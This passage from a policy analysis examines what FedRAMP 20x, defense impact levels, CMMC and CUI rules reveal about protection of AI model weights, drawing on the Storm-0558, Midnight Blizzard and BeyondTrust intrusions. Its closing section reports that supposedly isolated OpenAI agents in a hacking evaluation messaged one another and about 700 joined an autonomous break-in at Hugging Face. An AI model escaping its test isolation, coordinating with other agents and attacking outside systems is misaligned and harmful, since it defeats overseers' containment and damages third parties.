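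Perplexity received priority on November 19, 2025 (Nazzaro, 2025, *Perplexity becomes second AI platform cleared for FedRAMP prioritization*). An earlier Marketplace entry, FedRAMP's *Perplexity Enterprise and API Platform*, shows a Low certification dated February 1, 2026. The company later received a Class C pilot certification, and agencies were already using the product under that certification when FedRAMP opened the regular 20x route in August 2026.

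FedRAMP granted the first regular certification, at Class A, on August 25. Perplexity then became the first provider with a full Class C certification, which it announced on October 28, according to MeriTalk's *Perplexity Earns First Full FedRAMP 20x Class C Certification*.

| Service | Priority | Low | Moderate or Class C | Time from priority to last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise and API | September 2, 2025 | January 9, 2026 (129 days) | Pilot certification, April 27, 2026 | 237 days |
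| Perplexity Enterprise and API | November 19, 2025 | February 1, 2026 (74 days) | Full certification, October 28, 2026 | 343 days |

OpenAI and Perplexity met different requirements, so these times don't show that OpenAI moved faster. OpenAI was certified under the pilot. The final rules added further assurance requirements, according to MeriTalk, and Perplexity had to meet all of them. Perplexity's certification is therefore somewhat better evidence about the service it covers than OpenAI's is, even though both services are at Class C. FedRAMP originally limited pilot certifications to 12 months, but it has removed that limit for participants that show progress toward the full rules.

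Perplexity had a full Class C certification 58 days after FedRAMP began taking applications for that class, but most of the work took place during the earlier pilots, so new applicants may need longer. FedScoop reported that nearly 100 products, including some from Anthropic, had begun the process by early November.

On November 2, FedRAMP added a public Marketplace tab that lists, for each certified product, the outside services within its assessment scope, how the product uses each one, and whether each is certified. If an AI application sends its requests to another company's model, the model host should appear there. The tab could therefore show that a certified company doesn't hold the model weights, or that it relies on an uncertified host.

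### Developers with their own data centers

FedRAMP has so far designed 20x only for services that run on Rev5-certified infrastructure or platforms, whose physical security the provider can inherit. FedRAMP says that it chose this limit for speed and wide adoption, and that services with their own physical infrastructure are rare.

They may be less rare among leading AI developers, some of which build their own data centers. RFC-0033, FedRAMP's September 2026 proposal for the next phase of 20x, defines a service as self-hosted if it runs mainly on physical infrastructure that the provider operates. This includes rented space in someone else's building if the provider takes full responsibility for the equipment. A service that combines the provider's own machines with a cloud host is hybrid-hosted.

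A developer with its own data centers can choose among three routes:

- It can put a government version of its product on an accredited cloud and certify that version through 20x. This creates another copy of the weights, and the developer's own buildings remain outside the assessment.
- It can apply under Rev5 before June 11, 2027, usually with an agency sponsor. An assessor would then examine the developer's own physical security wherever it serves agencies, which would be much better evidence about the weights kept there.
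- It can wait for self-hosting rules, which FedRAMP plans to include in its Consolidated Rules for 2027.

AI developers may have little influence over those rules. FedRAMP will hold direct talks only with providers that have a Rev5 certification at Class C or D, at least 15 agency uses on record, and mainly self-hosted or hybrid services. Established cloud companies fit that description much better than OpenAI or xAI, although anyone can answer the public requests for comment. FedRAMP planned to publish the first request on November 4, but its changelog lists none through November 16.

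FedRAMP also hopes to reuse commercial data center certifications that providers already hold. This would save work, but outsiders would learn little more about a developer's data centers, because the developer would have those certifications anyway.

In another respect, 20x could reveal more about weight security than Rev5 does. FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, complained that the older process led companies to leave some of their best security improvements out of their government products, according to Federal News Network's *FedRAMP putting final pieces in place for major modernization effort* (2026). If 20x lets a company certify its ordinary commercial service, the certification will cover the machines that serve business customers and the weights on them.

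Anthropic is seeking a 20x certification for Claude Enterprise, which runs on its commercial infrastructure. If Claude Enterprise is certified without a separate government version, the certification will cover copies of the weights that no federal assessment of Anthropic has covered so far. OpenAI, by contrast, runs its FedRAMP service separately from its commercial service.

### The Class D pilot

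No service has a Class D certification through 20x yet. FedRAMP intends Class D for government work in which a security failure could cause catastrophic harm, including loss of life, and expects few commercial services to make the necessary investment.

FedRAMP published its general plan in September 2026 and followed it with detailed requirements, RFC-0036, on October 15. FedRAMP appears to have relaxed several points between the two proposals, judging by the account of RFC-0036 in *FedRAMP 20x Phase 4 Is Open* (2026) by Lazarus Alliance, which sells compliance services.

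| Subject | September proposal | October proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Experience at Class C | Six months without corrective action, once the pilot is over | The same, with some exemptions; pilot participants need a full Class C certification but no waiting period |
| Cloud host | Class D | Class C or D, or compliance with future self-hosting rules |
| Outside services | Class B, C or D required | Certified services recommended for handling federal customer data |
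| Foreign ownership, control or influence | A new group of Key Security Indicators | The provider tracks it and agencies decide whether it is acceptable |

The foreign-ownership indicators would address a way of obtaining weights that firewall tests can't detect. A foreign investor with enough control over a developer might get access to the model, or to plans of the systems that protect it, without breaking in. Agencies would at least know that the investor existed, but they would judge the danger to their own work. An intelligence service can also recruit an engineer at a company with no foreign owners. The other new indicators in the September plan concern automation, availability and support for agencies' reviews, so they seem to have little to do with theft.

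The schedule has also slipped since the September plan. On November 16, FedRAMP (2026) announced changes to this phase of 20x, and Lazarus Alliance reports that the pilot won't begin until January 2027. The phase will last until at least June, and FedRAMP expects to announce new dates by mid-December.

The delay gives more companies time to qualify. When FedRAMP announced Perplexity's full Class C certification on November 2, no other service had one. OpenAI's pilot certification isn't enough for entry. If xAI misses the June 2027 deadline for Rev5, it would normally have to hold a Class C certification for six months under the proposals before seeking Class D through 20x.

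### Fresh evidence, speed and staffing

At an event, Waterman asked the audience whether they would prefer a provider's yearly description of its security or months or years of data about what it did, "good and bad". The data is better for settings that change often. If a fault appears at a random time, on average a yearly assessment will find it after six months and a daily check will find it after 12 hours. A long record of failures and repairs is also harder to invent than a written statement of good intentions.

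The choice isn't quite as simple as Waterman suggests, because the provider produces both the data and the description. It writes the tests, chooses the thresholds and decides which machines to include. An assessor checks this work, but the provider hires the assessor. Written explanations also remain necessary, because a record of 40 passes means little unless the developer explains why it allows the destinations on its list.

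Speed by itself is weak evidence that a review was careless. According to Federal News Network, FedRAMP had more than 80 staff at the end of 2024, but fewer than 20 worked on assessments, and over a hundred services were waiting. Waterman moved nearly everyone to reviews. The backlog disappeared within six months, and the average review time fell from a year to under 30 days. Services must have spent much of that year in a queue. But the figures don't include how many hours reviewers spent on each service, which would be better evidence of a review's depth than the number of days.

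The special help participants received is also a reason for some caution. FedTech reports that the first three companies in the Moderate pilot each spent five to six hours with FedRAMP's leaders before submitting their packages. Thompson said FedRAMP wanted participants to succeed because they were investing in an experiment. This was probably a good way to learn whether the process worked, but the people judging the packages had helped the applicants prepare, and FedRAMP needed some of them to pass to show that 20x could work.

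Staffing is the more serious constraint. ProPublica counted only about two dozen employees, though Waterman said in February 2026 that more of them than ever were working on final assessments. FedRAMP finished reviewing only 13 of the 26 complete packages it received in the first pilot before the second began, partly because of the shutdown.

A staff of 24, each working 1,800 hours a year, would have 43,200 hours in total. FedRAMP spent 480 hours on Microsoft's GCC High before it first ended that review. At that rate, the staff could review 90 services a year if they did nothing else. GCC High was unusually large and difficult, so most 20x reviews should take far less time. But FedRAMP wants thousands of certified services, and spending even 20 hours a year on each of 2,000 services would take 40,000 hours, nearly all the time available.

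Jamison (2026) explains in *FedRAMP Proposes Program Certification Framework for Cloud Providers* that FedRAMP used to depend on agencies for full reviews because it lacked the resources to evaluate every assessment itself. FedRAMP 20x is supposed to make the initial review small enough for FedRAMP to do some reviews directly. It also removes the sponsoring agency, which was the first in government to read most Rev5 packages.

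Other agencies could take over some of that reading before they use a service. But as of May 2026, most had not reviewed a 20x package and many weren't sure what to do with one, according to FedTech. For the Class D pilot, FedRAMP proposed that at least three agencies complete an authorization to operate based on a pilot package. Several government teams would then at least review the new evidence while FedRAMP can still change the rules.

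FedRAMP requires providers to supply much of their information in a standard, machine-readable format, so a small agency team could use software to quickly find a missing test or an indicator that has been failing for weeks. A person would still need time to study the package and ask whether the developer had left a store of model weights off the list.

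## Defense impact levels and CMMC

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration has rebranded the Department of War, accepts a FedRAMP certification on its own only for the least sensitive data. For anything else, a cloud service also needs approval at a defense impact level (IL). A separate scheme, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), covers the computers on which contractors do their own work. Government information determines the scope of CMMC too, although CMMC looks more relevant to model weights because it examines a company's own systems.

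### The four levels

The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the department's networks, defines the levels in a guide for cloud providers. The table follows the January 2025 release, DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025). DISA's current release, issued on June 30, 2026, mainly changes the rules on personnel and facilities, according to *DoW CSP SRG V1R7* (2026), a summary by the consultancy InfusionPoints.

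| Level | Data allowed | Baseline and additions | Who can share the service | Connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Public information and some unclassified information that isn't CUI | FedRAMP Moderate, nothing added | Anyone, including the public | Internet |
| IL4 | CUI and other non-public military data | FedRAMP Moderate plus defense controls, or FedRAMP High plus a review of readiness and staff vetting | US government bodies, companies that support them and sometimes other companies | NIPRNet, the department's unclassified network, for most military users |
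| IL5 | CUI that needs more protection, and unclassified national security systems | FedRAMP High plus defense controls | Federal agencies and contractors running systems for them | As for IL4 |
| IL6 | Classified information up to Secret | FedRAMP High plus controls for national security systems and classified data | As for IL5, on dedicated infrastructure | SIPRNet, the department's Secret network, or other approved circuits |

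National security systems include those used for intelligence, military command and weapons. The impact levels skip 1 and 3 because the Defense Department merged those levels into 2 and 4.

A company's IL2 status provides no evidence beyond its FedRAMP authorization, because the department accepts any service with a FedRAMP Moderate or High authorization at IL2 without issuing its own written approval.

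The higher levels do add some protection for weights. IL5 keeps ordinary commercial customers out, which makes it harder for another customer to attack the machines from inside the same cloud. At IL4 and IL5, a service must also keep working if the department disconnects from the internet. An assistant that sent every prompt over the internet to the developer's commercial servers would fail that requirement. The model and a copy of its weights therefore have to be inside the approved service or somewhere the department can reach over its own connections.

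Before approving a service at these levels, DISA considers how the tools that manage it connect to the provider's corporate network. This matters because an intruder who took over an office account might use those tools to reach and steal the weights. But DISA's January 2025 guide contains no specific requirement for this connection.

### Who grants a provisional authorization

For IL4 and above, a component of the department must sponsor the service. An independent assessor tests it against the FedRAMP baseline and the department's additional requirements, DISA staff validate the results, and a DISA official signs a provisional authorization. Each military customer then issues an ATO for its own system. DISA normally has to grant the provisional authorization before the customer awards a contract, although the department's chief information officer can waive this requirement.

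DISA describes a provisional authorization as an "acknowledgement of risk", based on an evaluation of the service and the danger it could pose to defense networks. DISA does not have to consider the risk of the developer losing its weights.

Each authorization covers a specific service rather than the whole provider. AWS holds IL2 for its ordinary eastern and western US regions, IL4 and IL5 for GovCloud, and IL6 for its Secret Region. Google Cloud's *U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Provisional Authorization* limits the company's IL5 approval to specific products and requires customers to use its Assured Workloads restrictions and a paid support plan. An application that runs on an approved cloud still needs its own provisional authorization, because it has to meet many of the same controls.

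DISA's guide describes the authorization boundary as having two parts, the service and the provider's organization, and mentions the corporate network, policies and facilities. This probably does not bring a research cluster into the assessment, because DISA relies on FedRAMP packages, which are about agency data, and the passage explains that a service inherits the company's safeguards and remaining risks. An assessor could use the passage to ask about a corporate login system, but would have more trouble using it to demand an inspection of training machines.

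The Department of War (2025) announced its Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct in September 2025 to replace the Risk Management Framework, which its officials had used to select controls and authorize systems. The new construct has five phases and ten principles, according to MeriTalk, and emphasizes automation and continuous monitoring. *The Department of Defense Introduces Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct (CSRMC)* (2025), a summary by the law firm Akin, explains that the construct doesn't replace CMMC, but that contractors may eventually have to supply real-time monitoring data.

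The change has been limited so far for cloud providers. Judging by InfusionPoints' account, the June 2026 guide keeps the impact levels, the authorizing officials, and the plans of action and milestones. FedRAMP has eliminated those plans for providers, so a company that sells to both civilian and military agencies may have to record the same flaw in two ways.

### Microsoft's digital escorts

The personnel rules could be the most useful of the added defense requirements for preventing theft, because staff with valid access can get around many technical controls. A 2025 disclosure showed that the rules had worked poorly at one of the department's main suppliers.

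For nearly a decade, Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain the department's cloud systems, as ProPublica revealed that July. The department required people who handled sensitive data to be US citizens or permanent residents. Microsoft therefore had US staff with security clearances, known as digital escorts, supervise the foreign engineers. But the escorts often lacked the skill to judge what the engineers were doing.

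Suppose an engineer in China asks an escort to approve a script that repairs a storage fault. The escort can confirm who the engineer is and watch the work, but may not notice that the script also lets the engineer copy data out of the storage. If the storage held model weights, the engineer could copy those too. ProPublica reported this kind of exposure but did not report a known theft.

Microsoft said in July 2025 that it would stop using China-based engineers for defense systems. It had repeatedly claimed that it disclosed the arrangement to the government, but ProPublica found that its security plan for the Defense Department, like the one for GCC High, didn't mention foreign engineers. Microsoft declined to comment on the omission. It also declined to say whether engineers in other countries would take over the work or whether it would keep using escorts.

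Top defense officials said they hadn't known about the escorts, although Microsoft had developed the system to satisfy the department's earlier concerns about the company's foreign employees. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that foreign engineers "from any country" should never maintain or access the department's systems, according to ProPublica. He also ordered a review.

The rules that followed were less strict than Hegseth's statement. In September 2025, the department banned cloud vendors from using China-based personnel on its systems, as Nextgov's *Pentagon bans tech vendors from using China-based personnel following a ProPublica investigation* (2025) reported. But it still allowed workers from "non-adversarial countries". According to ProPublica, their escorts had to understand the technology, and providers had to keep logs that identified the worker and the escort, the worker's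 country of origin, the commands executed and the settings changed.

The case is strong evidence that a personnel rule can fail without anyone openly breaking it. Microsoft gave access to people who met the requirements, but they relied on the expertise of people who didn't. The practice did not come to light through official approval. According to ProPublica, Pentagon officials failed to notice it through three administrations.

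The June 2026 guide appears to close most of the gap. According to InfusionPoints, it treats all of a provider's staff with access to the systems as administrators. At IL4, IL5 and IL6, they need a Tier 3 background investigation, which the government also uses for Secret clearances. Escorting now applies only to people who enter a building but have no electronic access, such as cleaners and delivery workers. InfusionPoints acknowledges that "access" still needs interpretation. It also sells help with these rules, so it has an interest in making them sound demanding.

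A Tier 3 investigation is an improvement over FedRAMP's requirement that providers screen their own staff. It should make placing someone near the weights harder for a foreign intelligence service, though the service could still recruit an employee later. Some staff may also work for a time without an investigation, because providers can record missing investigations in a plan of action and ask the authorizing official to approve temporary access. For models on Bedrock, the investigation requirement covers AWS's staff but not the developer's.

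### Copies on classified networks

At IL6, the provider must run the service on infrastructure separate from that of its other services. It needs cleared facilities, and staff with access must be US citizens who are eligible to see classified information and need it for their work. DISA still expects the IL6 service to be an "exact or close copy" of the provider's commercial service.

A company usually can't obtain IL6 approval in advance to attract customers, because the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency has to clear the facility and can do so only once a classified contract is in place. A provider whose facility is already cleared under another contract can avoid the delay. Levels above Secret have their own policies, and the intelligence agencies offer separate cloud services for them.

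Anthropic offers Claude at IL6 through Bedrock in the AWS Secret Region. To deliver a model there, someone has to copy the weights from an unclassified system into the classified one. Users on the Secret network then send prompts to that copy, and the answers stay on that network.

This copy is probably one of the hardest to steal. An intruder with an engineer's stolen password couldn't log in from the internet, because users reach the service only through private connections. Getting a terabyte of weights out would require a corrupt insider, tampered equipment or a weakness in one of the few approved transfer routes. A leading intelligence service might still manage the theft, but would have little reason to try if the same weights were also on the developer's commercial servers and research cluster.

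If an agency fine-tunes a model on Secret documents, however, the new weights might reveal those documents, so the agency would presumably have to keep the weights on the classified system, and no identical copy would exist outside it. A thief would have to break into that system to get the agency's secrets, but could still get the model's general abilities by stealing the original weights from the developer.

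Copies of specialized government models can also exist in less secure places. Anthropic launched Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, in June 2025, according to Washington Technology's *AWS GovCloud gets high-level security approvals for Anthropic and Meta AI models*. Anthropic probably trained it on its own systems, so a copy of the weights may remain there.

The department doesn't assume that two copies of a service are equally secure. If a provider has a provisional authorization for its commercial cloud and builds a second version on government premises, the authorization doesn't cover the second version. Assessors have to repeat part of the assessment because the machines and location are different.

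A facility clearance can provide more evidence about the company as a whole, because the process can include reviewing its ownership, senior managers and governance. If a developer holds its own clearance, the government has probably examined, at least to some extent, whether foreign interests could influence it. AWS's clearance provides no such evidence about a developer that relies on AWS's cleared facilities.

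### CMMC and the contractor's own computers

CMMC applies when a contractor uses its own systems to handle government information. Suppose the department hires an AI developer to adapt a model for analyzing satellite images and sends it technical documents marked CUI. CMMC would cover the laptops and storage that hold the documents, as well as the systems that protect them, such as the login system and firewalls.

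The program's governing rule, part 170 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, sets three levels:

| Level | Information | Requirements | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Non-public information supplied or produced under a contract | 15 basic safeguards | Yearly, by the contractor |
| 2 | CUI | 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171, revision 2 | Every three years, by the contractor or an outside assessor, depending on the contract |
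| 3 | CUI that needs protection from advanced attackers | Level 2 plus 24 requirements from SP 800-172 | Every three years, by the department's own assessors |

A senior official at the contractor must also affirm each year that it still complies. A contractor that scores at least 88 out of 110 can receive conditional Level 2 status, but it must fix the remaining problems within 180 days and can't postpone the most important requirements.

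The department is phasing in the levels under a schedule it adopted in 2025. New contracts began to require self-assessments on November 10, 2025. Outside assessments at Level 2 follow on November 10, 2026, and Level 3 a year later. The requirements extend to all applicable contracts on November 10, 2028. The department buys many AI prototypes through "other transaction" agreements, which aren't subject to the ordinary acquisition rules, so a developer with defense work may not have to meet CMMC requirements.

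SP 800-171 suits weight security in one respect, because NIST derived it from the Moderate baseline to keep information confidential, and theft is a loss of confidentiality. Its requirements include multi-factor login, least privilege, audit logs, encryption and blocking network traffic by default. CMMC Level 3 adds a security operations center that runs around the clock and staff who search for hidden intruders. However, its 24 added requirements don't include dual authorization, so one engineer acting alone might still be able to copy the weights.

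The main limitation is again scope. A developer with 3,000 employees could confine its defense project to 40 laptops and one storage account, separate them from its other systems, and have only those assessed. Its Level 2 status would be accurate but would provide no direct evidence about the security of its research cluster.

### When weights could count as CUI

The scope would include the weights themselves if they were CUI. DISA's guide defines CUI as information that the government creates or possesses and that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits an agency to protect. It doesn't include information that a company keeps in its own systems and that didn't come from the executive branch or someone acting for it. The definition therefore excludes the weights of a model that a developer trained for itself on commercial and public data, however valuable or dangerous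 they are.

Weights fine-tuned on CUI may reproduce parts of it, so the agency could reasonably treat them as CUI, and the developer would then have to protect them under SP 800-171. But fine-tuning can also produce a small file, called an adapter, that changes how the original model behaves. The agency might treat only the adapter as CUI. SP 800-171 would then cover a machine that loaded both the adapter and the original weights, but not the developer's other copies of the original.

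The weights of a model built for the government under contract are more likely to count as controlled unclassified information, because the wider federal definition also covers information that a company creates on the government's behalf. The weights would still have to fall into a recognized category, such as technical information with a military use. The weights of a model trained to guide drones might qualify, while those of a model trained to sort public comments probably wouldn't.

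CUI status can also differ between identical copies of the weights. If a developer delivers its weights to an agency for use on the agency's own machines, the agency holds the developer's confidential business information, which the government can protect as CUI. The developer's original isn't CUI because it didn't come from the government. A federal employee could therefore be legally required to protect the weights under CUI rules that the developer doesn't have to follow.

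### Anthropic's SP 800-171 attestation

The private attestation that Anthropic cites for Claude Enterprise is a 2026 letter on SP 800-171, revision 3. The public can see which standard the letter uses and which product Anthropic applies it to, but customers have to sign a nondisclosure agreement to read it. Anthropic's help page doesn't name the assessor, list the systems covered or report any unmet requirements.

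The letter isn't a CMMC assessment, which uses revision 2 and has its own recognized assessors. It also may not satisfy DFARS 252.204-7012, a standard clause in defense contracts. The clause requires any outside cloud service that holds a contractor's CUI to meet the FedRAMP Moderate baseline or an equivalent. A contractor that put CUI into Claude Enterprise would also need to show that the service met that requirement.

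Anthropic doesn't treat the letter as equal to a defense approval. It told customers in its March guidance to use only the IL5 service on Bedrock for data covered by ITAR, the US export rules for military technology. ITAR restricts access by foreign nationals, so the host's personnel restrictions are especially important.

The attestation could still be more informative about weight security than the FedRAMP High accreditation of Claude on Bedrock, because an assessment of Claude Enterprise should include machines that hold Anthropic's own copies of the weights, not AWS's. But SP 800-171 is less demanding than the High baseline, and a letter that outsiders can't read is weak evidence that Anthropic implemented the standard well.

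A corporate standard would be much more useful if a developer applied it to weights as though they were CUI. The assessment would then cover every copy on the training cluster, in the checkpoint store and on researchers' machines, and the assessor would have to test the protections there. No federal rule requires a developer to do this for its own weights, though Congress has directed the department to plan AI security requirements that could build on CMMC. Meanwhile, a customer willing to sign Anthropic's nondisclosure agreement could check whether the letter covers the storage that Claude Enterprise loads its weights from.

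## Breaches and audits as evidence of what accreditation achieves

The best evidence that accreditation works would be a lower breach rate among accredited services than among similar services without it. A researcher would need to know how many services of each kind exist, how many had a serious breach in a given period and how often attackers targeted them. FedRAMP's Marketplace shows how many certified services exist. Breaches are much harder to count, because providers send incident reports to FedRAMP and their agency customers, not to the public, and companies without a certification have no reason to report to FedRAMP. Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Compliance Cautions*, a study of three other US security standards, that the efficacy of such standards "is not well understood".

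Even a complete count of breaches could mislead if attackers prefer accredited services because they hold government data. Suppose 100 accredited services together face 30 serious attacks a year and stop 90% of them, while 100 similar services without accreditation face 10 and stop 80%. The accredited group would have three breaches and the other group two, although each attack on an accredited service was half as likely to succeed.

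Serious breaches are also rare, which makes any effect of certification hard to detect. FedRAMP's July 2026 test of providers' emergency inboxes covered 662 services. If 1% of them had a serious breach each year, there would be about 6.6 breaches a year, and halving the risk would cut that to 3.3. But even if certification had no effect, about 10% of years would have three or fewer breaches, so a single year with few breaches would be weak evidence that certification works.

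Government audits can't easily fill this gap, because the Government Accountability Office and inspectors general mainly examine how agencies behave. They can check whether an agency has current ATOs or keeps up with security fixes, but an agency could do both and still use a cloud service that is easy to break into.

The remaining evidence is individual intrusions, which can at least show how an attacker got past the controls and whether the controls applied to the system where the attack began. The incomplete review of GCC High and Microsoft's use of digital escorts were failures of oversight, so they are less useful here than the three intrusions below.

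### The stolen Microsoft signing key

In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read email from 22 organizations and 503 related personal accounts. Investigators linked the group to the Chinese government. Its victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and it downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a group of government officials and private experts, published the fullest account in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

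The attack relied on a signing key. When someone logs in to an email service, the login system issues a token, a digital pass, and signs it with a secret key. The mail service lets the user in if the signature is valid. Anyone who has the key can make tokens in other people's names without knowing their passwords.

Storm-0558 had a key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts. Two further failures made it far more powerful:

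- Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021 but delayed doing so. It replaced consumer keys by hand, stopped replacing them altogether after a cloud outage in 2021, and had no automatic alert for old keys still in use.
- A flaw that Microsoft didn't know about let some business services, including email, accept passes signed with a consumer key.

Together, the key and the flaw gave the group access to essentially any Exchange Online mailbox in the world.

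When the review ended, Microsoft still didn't know how the group had obtained the key, although it had investigated 46 hypotheses. In September 2023 it published an explanation involving a file saved after a system crash. It soon realized it had no evidence that the file contained the key, but it didn't correct the statement until March 2024.

Microsoft thinks an intrusion in 2021 probably led to the theft of the key, but it has no direct evidence of a connection. In 2020 it bought Affirmed Networks, a maker of networking technology, and it believes Storm-0558 had already compromised the device of one of that company's engineers. Microsoft gave the engineer a corporate account, which the group used to enter Microsoft's corporate network between April and August 2021.

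The Cyber Safety Review Board doesn't specify which FedRAMP accreditation covered the agencies' mailboxes. The email service was presumably accredited, because the State Department used a government license for it and the board addressed several recommendations to FedRAMP. The board concluded that federal compliance requirements "do not consistently require sound practices around key management or token issuance", so the key management control in SP 800-53, SC-12, evidently wasn't enough.

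Other cloud companies had already built defenses against this kind of attack. Google had redesigned its login system to check credentials, where possible, against a database of those it had issued, which would expose a forged one. Amazon's system ties each signature to a specific action. Both companies also sell accredited cloud services. The federal scheme therefore appears to have accepted very different levels of protection for some of the most valuable secrets a cloud company holds, and an agency couldn't have seen the difference from the grade alone.

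The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. The department's security team had written a rule to detect unusual mailbox access. The rule depended on detailed logs that Microsoft provided only with a more expensive license. The Commerce Department, which lacked that license, couldn't fully investigate the intrusion into its own mailboxes.

The case applies fairly directly to model weights, since a developer without detailed logs may never learn how a thief got its weights, or even that they were stolen. The board recommended that cloud companies log all access to such keys and keep the logs for at least two years after a key expires. Weights take much longer to copy than a key, but a developer can't cancel stolen weights as Microsoft cancelled the key.

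### Microsoft's email and source code

In January 2024, Microsoft disclosed that another group, which it calls Midnight Blizzard, had entered some of Microsoft's own highly sensitive corporate email accounts. Nearly two months later, it said the group had also reached some of its source code repositories and internal systems. The US government has attributed the group to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The Cyber Safety Review Board didn't investigate this intrusion but cited it as further evidence of weak security management at Microsoft.

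A FedRAMP certification for a company's cloud products wouldn't normally cover the company's own email accounts, because they aren't a service it sells to agencies. They could come into scope if an intruder could use them to reach agency data, for example because staff had emailed one another a customer's password. Source code is less clear, because an intruder who changed it might affect a government product, but one who only read it would do no direct damage to agency data.

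This intrusion is the most similar of the three to a theft of model weights, because source code, like weights, is valuable property that a company creates for itself and keeps on internal systems. Microsoft had many accredited products, an enormous security budget and long experience with state attackers, and a state attacker still reached some of its code. An AI developer with one accredited product shouldn't expect that accreditation to protect its research systems.

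### BeyondTrust and the Treasury

BeyondTrust sells software that lets support staff control a user's computer remotely. On December 8, 2024, the company told the Treasury Department that an attacker had obtained a key that secured its cloud-based support service. According to the Treasury's letter to Congress, quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, the attacker used the key to override the service's security, control some Treasury employees' workstations and read unclassified documents. Fortune (2025) reported that the Treasury called it a "major cybersecurity incident" and blamed Chinese state hackers, and that China's foreign ministry called the accusation "groundless".

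The breach affected 17 customers of a product called Remote Support SaaS, according to *BeyondTrust Discloses Data Breach Details* (2025), an advisory from Western Australia's government security center (WA SOC). The attacker used the key to reset passwords in some customers' copies of the product.

It isn't clear whether the attacker broke into the accredited version. BeyondTrust (2024) announced a FedRAMP authorization at Moderate (now Class C) for its remote access products, including Remote Support, less than eight months before it warned the Treasury. A federal department would normally be expected to use the accredited version, which is a reason to think that was the one breached.

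There are also reasons to doubt that the key opened the government version. A later sponsored article in Industry Insider gives the product's name in FedRAMP's Marketplace as "Remote Support for Government", while the advisory mentions only Remote Support SaaS. CISA found no indication at the time that the breach had affected any other federal agency. With access to the government version, the attacker could perhaps have reached several agencies, although it might have chosen only one to avoid detection.

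SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that BeyondTrust "is also FedRAMP-authorized". That phrase describes the company, so it does not establish which product the attacker entered. If the attacker entered the accredited version, a Class C service lost control of a key that could override the service's security. If the attacker entered the ordinary commercial version, the breach reveals little about FedRAMP's controls, but it shows that an agency can buy from an accredited company without getting the accredited product.

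### Where the attacks began

The table shows a judgment of how FedRAMP's current scope rule would apply to the places where the attackers started or got in. It does not show what assessors examined at the time.

| Starting point | Inside the assessed scope? | Comparable risk to weights |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer signing key | Only if the provider expected it to affect agency mailboxes | A login for an unrelated product that also opens the weight storage |
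| Device of an engineer at an acquired company (link to the key theft unproven) | Probably not, unless the engineer could change the government service | A new employee's infected laptop on the research network |
| Microsoft's corporate email | Normally not | Passwords or access instructions in researchers' messages |
| BeyondTrust's infrastructure key | Yes, if it controlled the accredited version | A supplier's support tool on the computers of staff who can read the weights |

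A provider can't include a connection it doesn't know about. In 2023, Microsoft could reasonably have believed that a consumer key was unrelated to agency email, because the two login systems were supposed to be separate. An assessor who accepted that design would have had little reason to examine how Microsoft replaced its consumer keys.

The attackers needed that hidden connection because the emails they wanted were inside the government service. A thief who wants model weights wouldn't need one if the developer keeps identical copies on its research cluster.

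### Faults in the standards themselves

Stevens and colleagues looked for security problems that could remain even if an organization followed a standard perfectly. Six researchers went line by line through rules for federal tax information, payment cards and the electric grid, recorded every such problem, and rated its likelihood and severity.

| Standard | Controls | Problems found | High or extremely high risk |
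|---|---|---|---|
| IRS Publication 1075 (tax information) | 309 | 81 | 15 |
| PCI DSS (payment cards) | 851 | 46 | 8 |
| NERC CIP 007-6 (electric grid) | 79 | 21 | 5 |
| Total | 1,239 | 148 | 28 |

The researchers then asked four experts who worked with the standards to judge 49 of the problems. The experts confirmed 36 from their own experience, considered 10 plausible and rejected three. The researchers deliberately included most of the riskiest problems, so experts might not confirm the same share of all 148.

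None of the three standards is FedRAMP, but several of the problems are relevant to it:

- The payment card standard applied only to the part of a network that held card data. A company could pass with no security controls anywhere else, and an attacker could enter through the unprotected part. The researchers thought such an attack would be uncommon but could do critical damage. They reported that the standard's next version would cover the whole network.
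- The tax standard protected information that came from the IRS, but an organization could drop the protection if it obtained the same information from someone else. The CUI rules can treat two identical copies of model weights just as differently.
- The payment card standard let assessors look for misplaced card numbers on only a sample of machines, although software could have searched all of them.
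- The grid standard required organizations to keep 90 days of consecutive logs. The researchers warned that skilled attackers can remain hidden for years.

Some requirements even discouraged good security. The tax standard required regular password changes, which research has found encourage people to write their passwords down. The payment card standard added extra checks for companies that used certain optional safeguards, so a company could avoid failing those checks by not using the safeguards. An expert on the grid standard said that heavy fines, even for problems that companies reported themselves, discouraged them from looking for weaknesses.

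Compliance also takes staff time. One organization in the study assigned 10% of its workforce to it. New York City's cybersecurity agency spent about four months preparing for an audit that used the tax standard as a checklist. Some of that work presumably improved security, but people collecting evidence for an auditor have less time to look for intruders.

The study is good evidence that full compliance can leave serious gaps. It is much weaker evidence of how often attackers exploit them, because the researchers estimated likelihood from experience instead of counting breaches. They also assumed that organizations would do only what the text required. Two of the three rejected findings were rejected because of this assumption, as New York's experts said that encrypting whole tax records and running broader background checks were already standard practice. A well-run AI developer may likewise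 do more than FedRAMP requires, but its certification wouldn't show that.

The most famous example in the study is the retailer Target. In September 2013, auditors certified that it met the payment card standard, and that November it suffered a massive data breach. The case shows that a company can be breached within months of passing an audit, though one case can't show that the standard was useless.

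### GPT-5.6 in OpenAI's government product

OpenAI added GPT-5.6 models to its government product in August 2026. Kelley reported that one of them had taken part in an autonomous attack only weeks earlier. This was presumably the July attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

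If OpenAI followed FedRAMP's rules, the systems behind its government product had working login controls, monitoring and procedures for fixing flaws when the new models arrived. An agency could reasonably treat the certification as evidence of how OpenAI handles the agency's documents.

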